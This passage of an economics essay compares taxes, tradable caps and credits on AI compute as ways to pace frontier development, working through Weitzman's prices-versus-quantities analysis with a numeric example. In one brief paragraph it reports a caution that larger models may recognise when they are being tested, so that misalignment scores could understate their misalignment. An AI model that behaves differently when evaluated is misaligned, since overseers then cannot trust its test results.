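Most of the charges on AI that Americans proposed in 2026 were meant to raise money. According to Faivre and Cen, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill for a one-time, stock-based tax on large AI companies to start a public wealth fund, and Senator Mark Kelly proposed that technology firms pay into a fund for workers and infrastructure. Virginia's lawmakers approved what appears to be the first US tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. Supporters of a tax on compute itself include the former presidential candidate Andrew Yang. The economist Simon Johnson called such a tax a sensible way to slow automation, which is a different aim from raising money or reducing the risk of a catastrophe.

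Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a tax on tokens. The government would add a percentage to the price of a model's output. Only final consumers would pay it, and the money would go to the country where people use the model, even if the model runs elsewhere. Cloud companies would check the token counts, and if that check failed, they would use average figures or inspect the model directly. The tax is meant to give governments revenue if automation shrinks the income they now tax. Irwin and colleagues prefer taxing tokens to taxing FLOP because they think a FLOP tax would discourage innovation more.

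A token tax would do almost nothing to pace AI development. Faivre and Cen note that it does not cover training or developing models. It would tax customer service, which is where the AI Futures Project wants companies to move their compute.

Critics of compute taxes mostly argue against those meant to raise revenue. Albrecht relies on Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees's well-known result that governments should tax what consumers buy, not what firms use to make it. A tax on compute raises the cost of drug discovery, fraud detection and everything else that uses it. Albrecht also borrows a comparison from Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood's work on public finance in an AI economy, which likens a compute tax to taxing steel during the industrial revolution. Korinek also expects the tax to raise little money.

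ITIF's *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* adds that there is no revenue shortfall. The think tank calculates that labour's share of US income, now about 57%, would have to fall by 5 percentage points in a single year before tax revenue declined. Bayesian Investor, a blogger who had suggested a compute tax, replied to Albrecht that the tax was only for an emergency in which sudden job losses left the government a trillion dollars short after it had raised better taxes as far as it could.

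In the example, a price of 0.03 raises 0.45 but costs developers 0.15 more than that, because they give up computing that was worth more to them than it cost. If the charge is meant to raise money, that 0.15 is waste, and a tax on something else might avoid it. If the charge is meant to reduce harm, and each unit of compute does 0.03 of harm, then giving up 15 units prevents 0.45 of harm, three times the 0.15 loss. The charge breaks even at a harm of 0.01 per unit. Whether a risk charge is justified therefore depends on how harmful compute is, which Albrecht's steel comparison doesn't settle.

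Two of the objections apply whatever the tax is for. Albrecht expects any definition of taxable compute to be either so narrow that firms relabel their way around it or so broad that it covers everything with a processor. ITIF warns that companies would build abroad, and says some are already looking at Brazil, Mexico and the United Arab Emirates. Bayesian Investor thinks this would take years, because data centres are slow to move. But if the scheme is meant to reduce risk, relocation would be worse than a loss of revenue, because the same research would continue where auditors couldn't see it. A government could respond by charging developers under its jurisdiction for all their compute, wherever the chips are.

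### Two charges that politics moved

The US government has set administered charges in other fields and has changed them for reasons unrelated to harm or targets. In 1975 Congress made carmakers liable for a penalty if the average fuel economy of the cars they sold fell below a standard. The penalty was $5 per car for every tenth of a mile per gallon, so a company that sold a million cars and missed by one mile per gallon owed $50 million. The rate went up to $5.50 in 1997 and stayed there for about two decades despite inflation.

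In 2015 Congress ordered agencies to adjust their penalties for inflation, and the following year the road safety agency NHTSA announced that its penalty for missing fuel-economy standards would rise to $14. The first Trump administration tried to delay the rise and then to cancel it, but a federal appeals court blocked both attempts. NHTSA restored the $14 rate in 2022, and inflation adjustments later took it to $17. In July 2025 Congress cut the maximum penalty to zero but left the standards in law. NHTSA then told carmakers that they would owe nothing for model years from 2022 on.

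Congress did this through budget reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass fiscal measures by a simple majority. Faivre and Cen see this procedure as an advantage of taxing AI, since a tax could pass when other regulation is stalled. A later majority could use it to repeal the tax just as easily.

The other charge applies to AI chips. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from selling certain chips to China, in return for export licences. President Trump said he had first asked for 20%. In December he announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China in return for 25%. FDD's *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025) describes the H200 as nearly six times as powerful as the H20, the chip Nvidia could export until then. The think tank opposed the deal, arguing that it would help China's military and weaken future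 export controls.

These percentages came out of bargaining, not from any of the three methods. The share rose by two thirds, to 25%, for a chip nearly six times as powerful. In January 2026 the administration turned the 25% into an import tariff, which it collects when the chips pass through the United States on their way to China, probably because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

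## How trading sets a price

An authority that wants developers to use 15 units of compute in total can issue 15 credits, penalise anyone who uses a unit without one, and let developers trade the credits among themselves. The authority knows the total in advance and learns the price from the trading, so it doesn't have to guess how developers would respond to a charge.

### From a cap to one price

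The same two developers have A = 1 and A = 4, and compute costs 0.01 per unit. An extra credit lets a developer running x units run one more, which is worth A/x² to it and costs 0.01. The most it will pay for the credit is therefore A/x² - 0.01, which falls as x grows. Setting this amount equal to the credit price gives the number of credits each developer wants at that price.

| Credit price | Smaller developer | Larger developer | Total wanted |
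|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| 0.01 | 7.1 | 14.1 | 21.2 |
| 0.02 | 5.8 | 11.5 | 17.3 |
| 0.03 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| 0.05 | 4.1 | 8.2 | 12.2 |

Suppose the 15 credits start trading at 0.02. The developers want 17.3 in total, so at least one can't get all it wants, and it offers more because the work it can't do is worth more than 0.02 per credit to it. If the credits start at 0.05, the developers want only 12.2, and whoever holds the rest cuts the price to sell them. At 0.03 the developers want exactly 15, so nobody has a reason to raise or cut the price. With a cap of Q credits, the price settles at (3/Q)² - 0.01, which is 0.0125 for 20 credits and 0.08 for 10. The price is zero for 30 or more.

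An administered price would also have to be 0.03, but the authority would have to estimate developers' gains to find it. Here trading sets that price, and the authority can then learn from it what another unit is worth to developers, which it could not learn from any audit of the logs.

An auction can set the first price. Each developer submits a list of bids, one for every credit it might want. The authority accepts the highest bids until the 15 credits run out and charges every winner the lowest accepted bid. If both developers bid what the credits are worth to them, the lowest accepted bid is 0.03 and the auction raises 0.45. If the authority gives the credits away instead, the price appears when the recipients start trading.

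### What trading adds to a quota

If the authority gives each developer 7.5 credits and forbids trading, the last unit is worth about 0.018 to the smaller developer and 0.071 to the larger one. The quota therefore prevents some work worth about four times as much as some of the work it permits.

If the authority allows trading, the smaller developer will sell a credit for anything above 0.008, which is the 0.018 less the 0.01 it saves by not running the unit. The larger developer will pay up to 0.061. Each sale narrows the gap between these two prices, because the seller gives up more valuable work each time and the buyer gains less. After 2.5 credits have changed hands, both developers value another credit at 0.03 and trading stops. At that price, each is about 0.033 better off than under the quota. Trading reduces the cap's total cost to the two developers from 0.217 to 0.15, and they use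 15 units either way.

The smaller developer uses 5 units of compute and the larger uses 10, however the authority first distributes the 15 credits. If the smaller developer gets all 15, it keeps 5 and sells 10 for 0.30, which leaves it better off than before the scheme. If the larger developer gets all 15, it sells 5. In an auction, both buy what they need. The initial distribution only affects who receives the 0.45 that the credits are worth, and most of the lobbying over free credits would be about that money.

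The 0.067 may not be a net gain, because trading moved 2.5 units to the developer that was already bigger. That is harmless if every unit of compute is equally risky. But if the danger comes mainly from the largest research programme, it matters that the untradable quota held that programme to 7.5 units and the market let it reach 10. A regulator worried about a race to the frontier might reasonably prefer the quota.

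The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) describes a scenario in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow the race to superintelligence. Participating countries let production of robots and compute grow no more than fourfold a year. They auction permits to build them, let buyers trade the permits, and pay out the revenue as a "Citizen's Dividend". *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) classes this as a tax on capital combined with a universal payment. Ownership of the machines stays concentrated, but the tax is harder to evade because companies pay before they build. Permits to build chips control how the chips are used less precisely than credits for using them, because an owner can switch a chip from customer service to research without buying another permit.

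*Plan A by AI 2040*, a review posted on the forum LessWrong, quotes figures for 2032 from the scenario it reviews. In it, the US caps robots at 80 million and chips at 5 billion H100-equivalents, and robot permits cost roughly $200,000 each. The reviewer expects the permits would cost more. The AI Futures Project presents the policy as a recommendation and its effects as predictions, so the $200,000 is a forecast about an imagined world. It illustrates that a generous cap can still produce a high price, because the price depends on how far demand exceeds the cap. In the scenario, demand grows more than fourfold a year.

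### What one price depends on

When only two developers trade, the price depends partly on who bargains better. The 2.5 credits the smaller developer sells are worth about 0.017 each to it and about 0.043 each to the larger one, so they could settle on any price in between. With dozens of buyers and sellers, a seller who held out for 0.04 would lose the sale to one asking 0.035. Frontier AI has only a handful of big developers, and one of them might be able to move the price by itself.

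Trading in compute itself gives some idea of how rough a new market can be. Hindustan Times' *AI compute is the new oil*, from October 2026, describes buyers finding second-hand capacity through informal brokers on WhatsApp and Telegram, because chips differ by model, location and rental period. Newcomer's *Compute Crunch?* reports that two big exchange operators, CME and ICE, plan futures contracts tied to chip rental prices but still lack regulatory approval. The US derivatives regulator has asked for public comment on compute futures, and the largest open question is whether compute is standardised and interchangeable enough to support them. Credits would be easier to trade, since the regulator defines the unit and can keep a register of holders. But they would be interchangeable only because a conversion table sets how many hours on one chip count as an hour on another.

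The price also depends on trusted measurement. Suppose the larger developer hides a fifth of its compute. It now needs fewer credits, so the price drops from 0.03 to 0.023. At that price, the honest developer uses 5.5 units and the dishonest one uses 11.9, so the real total is 17.4 under a cap of 15, even though every log and credit would still match. Casper and colleagues recommend counting all the compute a developer uses to produce a finished system, including experiments that turn out to be unnecessary. They are particularly concerned about distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's outputs. If only the final run counted, the compute that went into the stronger model would need no credits.

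Finally, the cap has to hold. If the penalty for a missing credit is lower than the market price, developers will pay the penalty and exceed the cap. If they expect the government to issue more credits whenever the price gets too high, they will pay less for credits today. Banking lets developers exceed the cap in a given year, but only by the amount they saved earlier.

Even if a cap holds, the permit price may have little effect on who cuts back. The economists Abrell and Rausch distinguish between creating a permit market in law and having a market price that actually decides this. Budgets, mandates and performance standards may already have settled most of the cuts, so the price of allowances affects only the rest. In the example, suppose a separate safety rule limits the larger developer to 8 units. The smaller one can use the remaining 7, and credits trade at about 0.010, while another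 unit would be worth 0.053 to the larger developer if the rule allowed it. Anyone who took 0.010 as the cost of limiting compute would greatly underestimate it. This could easily happen in AI, where most pacing proposals consist of rules for individual companies.

### Bornstein and Bedi's cap on inference

In *AI Cap-and-Trade*, Bornstein and Bedi (2026) propose a trading scheme for AI and model it mathematically. They want to cut energy use and give academics and small companies a way to earn money from efficient methods. The scheme caps only inference for consumers, which reflects that pacing isn't among their aims. They limit it this way because they think a cap on all computing would be unrealistic and would damage research.

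A cap on inference would cover a lot of compute. Bornstein and Bedi estimate that OpenAI answers 2.5 billion prompts a day at about 8 × 10^14 FLOP each. That comes to roughly 7 × 10^26 FLOP a year, the same order of magnitude as training a frontier model. But capping only inference would give developers a reason to move chips from serving customers to training, which is the opposite of what the AI Futures Project wants.

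Each company would receive free allowances, measured in units of power, according to a formula borrowed from carbon markets:

A = O × B × C

A company receives A = O × B × C allowances. O is its output, measured as the FLOPs it has been using, perhaps as a two-year rolling average. B is a benchmark for how many watts a FLOP should take. C is an "assistance factor", normally 1, which the authority can raise for a company that runs on clean energy or lower for one that broke the rules the year before. A company whose own hardware takes E watts per FLOP can then run F = A/E FLOPs. If the benchmark is 0.9, a company with an output of 100 gets 90 allowances, which cover 120 FLOPs if its hardware takes 0.75 watts per FLOP but only 90 if it takes 1. The more efficient company can sell or bank its surplus allowances. Bornstein and Bedi make the allowances free because they fear "AI leakage", meaning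 that companies would move abroad to avoid paying for them.

The model starts with a company that gets -1/x^k from x FLOPs and pays a for each one. A larger k means that extra FLOPs stop helping sooner. Theorem 1 gives the company's best choice without any scheme:

x* = (k/a)^(1/(k+1))

With k = 1 and a = 0.01 this is the smaller developer's 10 units. Bornstein and Bedi then let the company buy or sell allowances at a price b per FLOP. If it sells y of them (a negative y means it buys), it can use no more than F - y. Using one more FLOP now costs a + b, because the company either buys an allowance for it or gives up the chance to sell one. So Theorem 2 has

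x* = (k/(a + b))^(1/(k+1)) and y* = F - x*

Since b is positive, x* is smaller than before, and Bornstein and Bedi conclude that companies in a cap-and-trade system provably use fewer FLOPs.

### Where the model stops short of a market

The proof is correct, but it takes the price as given. Bornstein and Bedi describe b as "a set price", and no equation in the model makes the number of allowances bought equal the number sold. The formula for x* would be the same if b were a tax. The formula also doesn't include the company's allocation F, so a company with no free allowances and one with a thousand would use the same amount of compute and differ only in how much money they had.

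Suppose every company has k = 1, a cost of 0.01 and an allocation of 10, and the price is 0.01. By Theorem 2, each company uses 7.1 units and tries to sell its other 2.9 allowances. But no company wants to buy, so the price falls to zero and each company goes back to using 10 units. The reduction in Theorem 2 doesn't happen because the authority issued as many allowances as companies would use at a price of zero.

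The model also requires total use to equal total allocation. For the two developers, this means 3/√(0.01 + b) = 15, so b = 0.03. The size of the cap then determines the price, which determines how much each company uses.

Bornstein and Bedi also show that a company with a large enough allocation ends up better off than without the scheme, but this doesn't mean every company can be better off at once. In the example, at a price of 0.03, the smaller developer is better off if it gets more than 6.7 free credits and the larger one if it gets more than 13.3. Together they would need at least 20, and there are only 15.

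Allocating by past use causes a different problem. In carbon markets, O might be tonnes of steel, and a steelmaker gets no extra allowances for emitting more carbon per tonne. Here FLOPs replace steel and power replaces carbon. The formula could reward efficient hardware quite well, but it can't limit compute, because a company that runs more FLOPs this year qualifies for more allowances later. Those later allowances would offset much of the price of an allowance bought at 0.03, so the real charge on a FLOP would be well below 0.03.

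Bornstein and Bedi expect the benchmark to fall as companies become more efficient, and the total number of FLOPs to fall with it. Whether the total falls depends on timing. If the authority sets the benchmark at last year's average and new hardware needs 30% fewer watts per FLOP this year, the allowances add up to last year's power use, which is now enough for 43% more FLOPs. The total would shrink only if the authority set the benchmark below what companies currently achieve and kept it there as they improved.

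### Christoph's risk-weighted permits

In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, written for the World Economic Forum in 2026, Joel Christoph, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, proposes a permit market for high-stakes training runs. A regulator would identify these runs by compute thresholds and signs of capability, and cap the total compute available for them in each period. Developers would buy and trade permits counted in units of compute. Auction revenue would pay for audits, evaluations and safety work in countries that can't afford them. Random audits and escalating penalties are meant to make complying cheaper than evading.

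Unlike a flat credit, Christoph's permits carry a risk multiplier. Independent evaluators would examine each developer's safeguards and the potential for misuse, and a developer that did well would owe fewer permits per unit of compute. This would give developers a financial reason to invest in safety. It would also help keep trading from sending compute to the biggest developer, provided the evaluators gave riskier developers a higher multiplier.

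The multiplier is an administered ratio between prices. If the larger developer owes half a permit per unit of compute and the smaller one owes a whole permit, the larger one pays half as much per unit, whatever the permit price. Evaluators set the number of permits required per unit of compute, so trading determines only the price of a permit. Setting the multiplier therefore involves all the difficulties of setting a price by judgement, including lobbying and the lack of any data on rare disasters.

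A multiplier below 1 also loosens the cap. In the example with 15 permits, giving the larger developer a multiplier of 0.5 lowers the price to about 0.011. The larger developer then uses 16.1 units of compute and the smaller one 6.9, for a total of 23. If the larger developer's multiplier were 2, the total would be 9.4. A regulator that wanted exactly 15 units would have to rescale the multipliers each period, and one developer's bill would then rise because another had passed its evaluation.

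Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, shows one way a regulator might calculate a multiplier, though his proposal involves no trading. He multiplies a model's training compute by a score for autonomy and a score for reach, each between 0 and 1. A model with 10 units of compute, an autonomy score of 0.8 and a reach score of 0.5 counts as 4 units. A model in a sealed test environment would otherwise count as almost nothing, so Mehta sets a minimum reach score for very capable models. He measures autonomy against the most autonomous system in the sector, which suits his aim of monitoring the whole industry. In a permit scheme, however, whenever the leader built something more autonomous, everyone else's autonomy score would drop and they would owe fewer permits for the same training run.

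Christoph compares his multipliers to the risk weights that decide how much capital a bank must hold against each loan, and says that imperfect pricing is still better than none. But when regulators let large banks calculate many of their own risk weights, the weights came out suspiciously low, and the regulators eventually agreed on a floor. The AI Futures Project has a related worry about its own idea of letting outside assessors limit the risk each company may run. A government could abuse such assessments to punish a company it disliked, whereas a limit on compute applies to every frontier company equally. Christoph's permits give up some protection against such abuse in return for rewarding safety.

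### Credits without a fixed total

A baseline-and-credit system, which Bornstein and Bedi call a credit program, has no cap. Instead, the authority sets a baseline for each company. A company that stays under its baseline earns credits for the difference, and a company that goes over has to buy them. The credits trade at a market-set price, as they would under a cap, but the authority doesn't fix how many there will be.

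With two developers and a baseline of 7.5 units each, the outcome is the same as with a cap of 15: the smaller one uses 5 units, earns 2.5 credits and sells them at 0.03. The results differ when a third developer, identical to the smaller one, arrives. Under the cap, three developers compete for 15 credits, so the price doubles to 0.061 and total use stays at 15. Under the baseline system, the newcomer gets its own 7.5 units, so total use rises to 22.5 and the price drops to 0.022. A company could also get an extra baseline by splitting in two, or by registering a subsidiary with no plans to train anything, and sell the resulting credits.

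Pacing proposals that limit capabilities research to a share of each company's compute would become baseline-and-credit systems if companies could trade their unused shares. Dean and Larsen use a 15% limit in their estimate of a one-year delay. Under that limit, two companies with 100 units of compute each could do 30 units of capabilities research between them, however they divided it. If one of them doubled its compute, the total could rise to 45 within the rules.

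Baselines are even harder to set when a company wants credit for something it decided not to do. Christoph mentions that carbon markets suffered from questionable offsets, which are credits earned outside the cap for avoiding emissions that supposedly would have happened otherwise. The AI equivalent would be a developer claiming credits for a training run it had cancelled. An auditor can check from the logs that the run never took place, but not whether the developer ever intended to do it.

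## Choosing which mistake to risk: price or quantity

An authority that knew exactly what compute was worth to each developer could charge 0.03 a unit or issue 15 credits, and total use would be 15 either way. A real authority would be guessing, and the value of compute could change the week after it decided. Until its next review, it can hold either the price or total use steady, but it has to let the other move.

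The guess could easily be far off. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, interviewed Anthropic staff, saw internal data, and found the company developing its models around twice as quickly as a year earlier. McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research, and Anthropic redacted details of what was driving the acceleration. An authority would need to know more than that to work out what developers would pay for another unit of research compute.

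### How far each one moves

In the running example, a new training method that made compute far more useful might quadruple the two developers' values of A, from 1 and 4 to 4 and 16.

| What changes | Total use if the price stays at 0.03 | Credit price if the cap stays at 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15 | 0.03 |
| Both values of A quadruple | 30 | 0.15 |
| Both values of A fall to a quarter | 7.5 | 0 |
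| The cost of compute halves | 16 | 0.035 |
| The cost of compute doubles | 13.4 | 0.02 |

When A quadruples, the fixed price lets total use double to 30 units, the amount developers used before the scheme. The cap holds use at 15, and credits cost five times as much. Changes in the cost of chips matter much less. So the choice between a price and a cap is mostly about how to handle changes in the value of compute.

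### Weitzman's formula

In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), the economist Martin Weitzman worked out whether fixing a price or fixing a quantity leads to less costly mistakes on average. He imagined an authority that must set one or the other before it knows what compliance will cost, and then cannot change it for a while. When his analysis is applied to compute, the quantity is restriction, meaning the compute that developers would have used but give up because of the scheme. His formula for comparing the two options has three inputs.

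- C'' is the slope of the marginal cost of restriction. Developers give up their least useful work first, so each further unit costs them more than the one before, and C'' is the size of that increase. In the example it is about 0.0053 when total use is 15.
- B'' is the slope of the marginal benefit of restriction, where the benefit is the harm avoided. If every unit of compute does the same harm, B'' is zero. If harm per unit climbs as total use grows, B'' is negative, and the faster the climb the more negative it is.
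- σ² is the variance of the authority's error about marginal cost, or the average of the squared error.

If giving up compute costs developers α more per unit than the authority expected, they still give up the planned amount under a cap. Under a price, they stop once another unit would cost them more than the price, which is α/C'' units short of the planned amount. Giving up those remaining units would have cost them more than the price, by almost nothing for the first and by α for the last, so developers save an average of α/2 per unit beyond the price.

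The public bears the harm from the units that developers keep. At the planned level a unit does harm equal to the price, and each further unit does a little more, by -B''. On average the harm therefore exceeds the price by (-B''/2) × (α/C'') per unit. Multiplying the saving and the harm by the number of units, α/C'', gives the net gain from having chosen a price:

α²/(2C'') + B''α²/(2C''²)

The sum is the same when α is negative and developers give up more than planned. Averaging over all the possible errors turns α² into σ², and the advantage of a price over a quantity is

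Δ = σ²(B'' + C'')/(2C''²)

A price is better when Δ is positive, which happens when harm per unit climbs more slowly than the cost of restriction.

If the authority's error in the example is 0.01 in either direction, a fixed price leaves use about 1.9 units above or below 15. When every unit does the same harm, the fixed price does better than the cap by about 0.009. When each extra unit does 0.016 more harm than the last, the cap does better by about 0.019. The two are equal when each extra unit does 0.0053 more harm than the last, which means the twentieth unit does nearly twice the harm of the fifteenth.

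The size of σ² affects how much the choice matters but not which option is better. The authority's uncertainty about harm isn't in the formula because neither a fixed price nor a fixed cap responds to news about harm, so that uncertainty hurts both equally. This result is odd for AI, where harm is the biggest unknown. An authority could be badly wrong about how harmful compute is and still choose correctly between a price and a cap, provided it was right about how fast harm rises.

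Weitzman also noted that a price can go wrong far more badly than a cap. If developers respond very strongly to price (C'' close to zero), a small pricing error produces a huge swing in use, and if harm climbs steeply, even a small swing does a lot of damage. Weitzman's example is a rescue operation that needs a certain number of flights. Ordering airlines to supply the planes would be inefficient, but it beats naming a price for flights and hoping the right number turn up. A price has a comparably large advantage only in a narrow set of cases. An authority pricing compute would be very uncertain about how strongly developers respond, which further strengthens the case for a cap unless every unit does the same harm.

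Weitzman's basic model has one producer. With several, a price has an extra advantage over separate quotas, because it moves production to whoever can do it most cheaply. A tradable cap shares that advantage, since trading makes the developers behave like a single producer. The formula above then applies to the total. Choosing the right cap is no easier than choosing the right price, because both require the same information. The target of 15 in the example looks easier to choose only because the example takes it as given.

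### When harm rises along with demand

The simple formula assumes that the authority's errors about cost and about harm are unrelated. Weitzman gives the version for related errors in a footnote, with σ_bc for their covariance, which is positive when harm and cost tend to exceed expectations together:

Δ = σ²B''/(2C''²) + (σ² - 2σ_bc)/(2C'')

Even when every unit does the same harm and B'' is zero, the case that suits a price best, a price does worse than a cap if harm per unit tends to rise by more than half as much as the value of compute does. For example, if another unit becomes worth 0.01 more to developers and does 0.006 more harm, a fixed price lets use grow too much, and a cap that allows no growth comes closer to the ideal. Stavins (1996), in *Correlated Uncertainty and Policy Instrument Choice*, found that related errors can turn a recommendation for a price into one for a quantity,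 and thought the opposite reversal less likely.

Research compute probably fits this pattern. A method that makes an hour of training more valuable usually does so by making the resulting model more capable, and most of the danger comes from capability. A fixed price would then let use grow just as each hour became riskier.

Some evidence points the other way. According to IT之家, larger recent Anthropic models score lower on an automated test for misaligned behaviour, from 3.19 for the small Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan cautions that larger models are also better at recognising when they're being tested, so the scores may understate their misalignment. If credits also covered customer service, demand could jump for reasons that have little to do with danger.

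### Harm that builds up over years

Climate economists had to adapt the formula because carbon dioxide does its harm as an accumulated stock, and one year's emissions make up only a small part of that. Newell and Pizer (1998), in *Regulating Stock Externalities Under Uncertainty*, multiply the slope of marginal harm by two extra factors. The first reflects how long the stock lasts. With a discount rate r, a decay rate δ and harm that grows at a rate g, it is

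(1 + r)/((1 + r) - (1 + g)(1 - δ)²)

The other factor reflects how long an error about costs persists from one year to the next. Both factors favour quantity limits, because overshoots under a fixed price accumulate. But the slope they multiply is tiny for carbon, since another year of emissions hardly changes the stock. Newell and Pizer found that a price on greenhouse gases would produce almost five times the net gain of a quantity limit.

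The AI equivalent of the stock might be accumulated research, meaning the methods, data and trained models that make the next dangerous system easier to build. The first factor depends heavily on how long this research stays useful. At a discount rate of 5% with no growth in harm, it is 21 if research never goes out of date and 1.3 if half of it becomes obsolete each year. Errors would probably persist too, since a method that raises the value of compute this year will still raise it next year.

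Economists' usual advice to tax carbon is weak support for taxing compute, because the reason behind it is largely missing in AI. Newell and Pizer find that prices are generally better when the best policy cuts the flow by less than about 40%, unless the stock is less than about twenty times the yearly flow or benefits and costs diverge by more than 10% a year. If the use of compute tripled every year, all past use would equal half of the current year's, so AI would fall well inside the first exception. It would probably fall inside the second as well, given how fast the field moves.

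### Sharp thresholds and smooth harm

In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* (June 2026), the blogger Felipe Calero applies similar reasoning to AI. Calero argues that caps suit harms that jump at some level of compute, such as a catastrophe caused by a misaligned model, while taxes suit harms that grow smoothly, such as job losses, because they let the most valuable work continue and price out the rest. Calero adds that a tax is an awkward way to enforce a known limit. Someone who wants to prevent training runs above 10^27 FLOP would have to guess the tax rate that discourages them, whereas a cap could forbid them.

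In Weitzman's terms, B'' is hugely negative at a sharp threshold. Suppose the developers in the example can safely use up to 20 units, and any more causes a disaster. A cap of 15 keeps use below the threshold, but with a price of 0.03, use rises to 30 when A quadruples. The extra 15 units are worth 1.05 to the developers after paying for chips, so the cap is the better choice if the disaster would cost more than 1.05, as any real catastrophe surely would.

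No authority knows where such a threshold lies, and this uncertainty weakens the argument for fixing the quantity. What developers did safely in earlier years is little guide, because better algorithms change what a unit can do. Suppose the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 60 units, and crossing it causes a loss of 1.8. Each extra unit then has a one-in-sixty chance of causing the loss, so its expected harm is 0.03. Because this expected harm is the same for each extra unit, the marginal harm curve is flat, and Weitzman's formula favours a price.

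When A quadruples, the price outperforms the cap by 0.6, even though the chance of disaster rises from 25% to 50%. Most people would find that result hard to accept. It holds only because the loss from a disaster, 1.8, is small next to what the developers gain. If the loss were 100, expected harm would be about 1.67 per unit, and the right price would limit use to about 2 units at the original level of demand.

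Better knowledge of the threshold changes the answer. If tests showed that it lay between 15 and 20 units, a cap of 15 would be right even after demand quadrupled, since the next unit would be worth 0.15 to developers but cause 0.36 in expected harm. Calero's argument for caps therefore depends on tests that can locate the threshold fairly precisely. Without them, regulators setting a cap have to guess the threshold, just as they have to guess demand when setting a tax.

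Compute is also a loose measure of harm. One developer might need twice as much compute as another to reach the same dangerous capability, so even a sharp threshold for harm becomes blurry when measured in compute. Taxing compute has a similar problem when harm rises gradually. Irwin and colleagues point out that if a company produces the same 1,000 tokens with half the FLOP, it displaces as much human work as before but pays half as much FLOP tax. Calero wants to tax deployment to slow job losses, and to limit research compute separately.

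In *Notes on Potential Future AI Tax Policy*, the AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz argues that a tax can't help against a rapid jump in capabilities, and that it would delay progress only slightly unless it made up most of the marginal cost of computing. The charge of 0.03 in the example is three times the cost of the compute, and it halves use.

### When one developer matters more than the total

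If most of the danger comes from the largest research programme, neither a price on compute nor a cap on the total controls that programme's size. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities*, which extends Weitzman's analysis to permit markets, finds that fixed quotas can beat tradable ones when the regulated goods aren't close substitutes, and that tradable quotas are never the best choice when the benefits of restricting each good are independent. Two developers that could each cause a disaster alone may be closer to the independent case than two power stations emitting the same gas.

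In *Prices vs. Quantities*, Kang (2026) considers an authority that knows the average harm per unit but not which users do more harm per unit than others. If it can choose any schedule of charges and wants the best result in the worst case, it should cap each user's quantity and charge nothing below the cap. A uniform tax is best only if the authority knows that users with the strongest demand tend to do less harm per unit.

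In the example, the average harm is 0.03, and Kang's reasoning gives a ceiling of about 7.9 units for each developer. Under a charge of 0.03, one developer uses 5 units and the other uses 10. The table shows the sum of the developers' lost benefit, their chip costs and the harm, so lower figures are better.

| Source of the harm | Charge of 0.03 | Ceiling of 7.9 units each |
|---|---|---|
| Only the smaller developer | 1.05 | 1.26 |
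| Both equally | 1.20 | 1.26 |
| Only the larger developer | 1.35 | 1.26 |

A tradable cap of 15 would score the same as the charge, because trading also leaves the developers at 5 and 10 units. The ceiling is better only in the last row, which is the case that people worried about a race to the frontier have in mind. Calero similarly notes that a tax loses its appeal if the companies willing to pay most are also the riskiest, as they might be if the worry is that AI will speed up its own development. But Calero also warns that ceilings on companies hold back only the leaders, so others catch up. That could make things worse if the main danger is many developers racing at the same level.

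### What a tight cap costs

The argument for a fixed price is strongest when the authority has set the cap too low. If A quadruples and each unit still does 0.03 of harm, holding use at 15 units instead of 30 avoids 0.45 of harm but costs developers 1.05. Hardly anyone would notice the net loss of 0.6, because it consists of research that nobody did. Calero thinks an overly aggressive cap could devastate the industry, whereas a tax makes the economic damage more predictable. A cap set too high has no effect on use. If A falls to a quarter, credits are worthless and developers go on using 15 units, when a charge of 0.03 would have cut their use to 7.5.

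Fluctuating credit prices also cause planning mistakes, because companies have to forecast the price and sometimes get it wrong. Weitzman's model leaves out these errors. Aldy and Armitage (2022) add them in *The Welfare Implications of Carbon Price Certainty* and find that they strengthen the case for a fixed price, with larger errors strengthening it more. This seems likely to matter for AI, where companies commit money to data centres years before they use them.

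A cap also creates what Calero calls an overhang, a gap between what developers are doing and what they could do as chips and algorithms keep improving. After A has quadrupled, lifting the cap would let use jump from 15 units to 60, while abolishing the charge would let it jump from 30 to 60. The larger the overhang, the more a developer gains by breaking the limit and the harder the limit is to enforce. A tax leaves a smaller overhang because developers use more compute as it becomes more valuable to them. Calero acknowledges that this also means the tax restrains them less over time.

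Smaller companies have the most to lose from a hard limit. In WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026), David Bellamy, of the Institute of Foundation Models in the United Arab Emirates, says that whoever has the strongest model when a freeze begins would dominate the market. He puts the institute's own model about six months behind the leaders. Under a fixed price, a newcomer pays the same 0.03 a unit as everyone else and can start computing without anyone's agreement. If it has to buy credits under a tight cap, it may pay 0.15, possibly to a rival. But Bellamy's complaint applies more strongly to a ban on better models than to a tradable cap, under which a newcomer can at least buy credits.

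A tight cap could also shrink the US lead over China, though perhaps by less than it seems. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese labs are about six to seven months behind, and notes that each step up in capability requires multiplying compute. US developers that gave up a large share of their compute would therefore lose proportionally less capability. Doubling compute doesn't double capability either, so an overshoot under a fixed price is also less alarming.

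An authority could also limit the damage from a fixed price by reviewing it often. Weitzman's comparison matters only while the price or cap is fixed, and Stavins (2022), in *The Relative Merits of Carbon Pricing Instruments*, finds that taxes and trading systems perform similarly when governments design them to be comparable. If an authority received usage reports every two weeks and saw use double, it could raise the price within a month, provided the law allowed it. That would still be too late for a training run that had already crossed a dangerous threshold, so a fixed price is a poor way to control the few runs that might cross one.

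## How much credit prices have moved

In the running example, the price of credits under a cap of 15 rose from 0.03 to 0.15 when compute became four times as valuable, and fell to zero when compute lost three quarters of its value. Prices have moved about as far in several credit markets that governments set up, often within a year.

| Market | Price before | Price after | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
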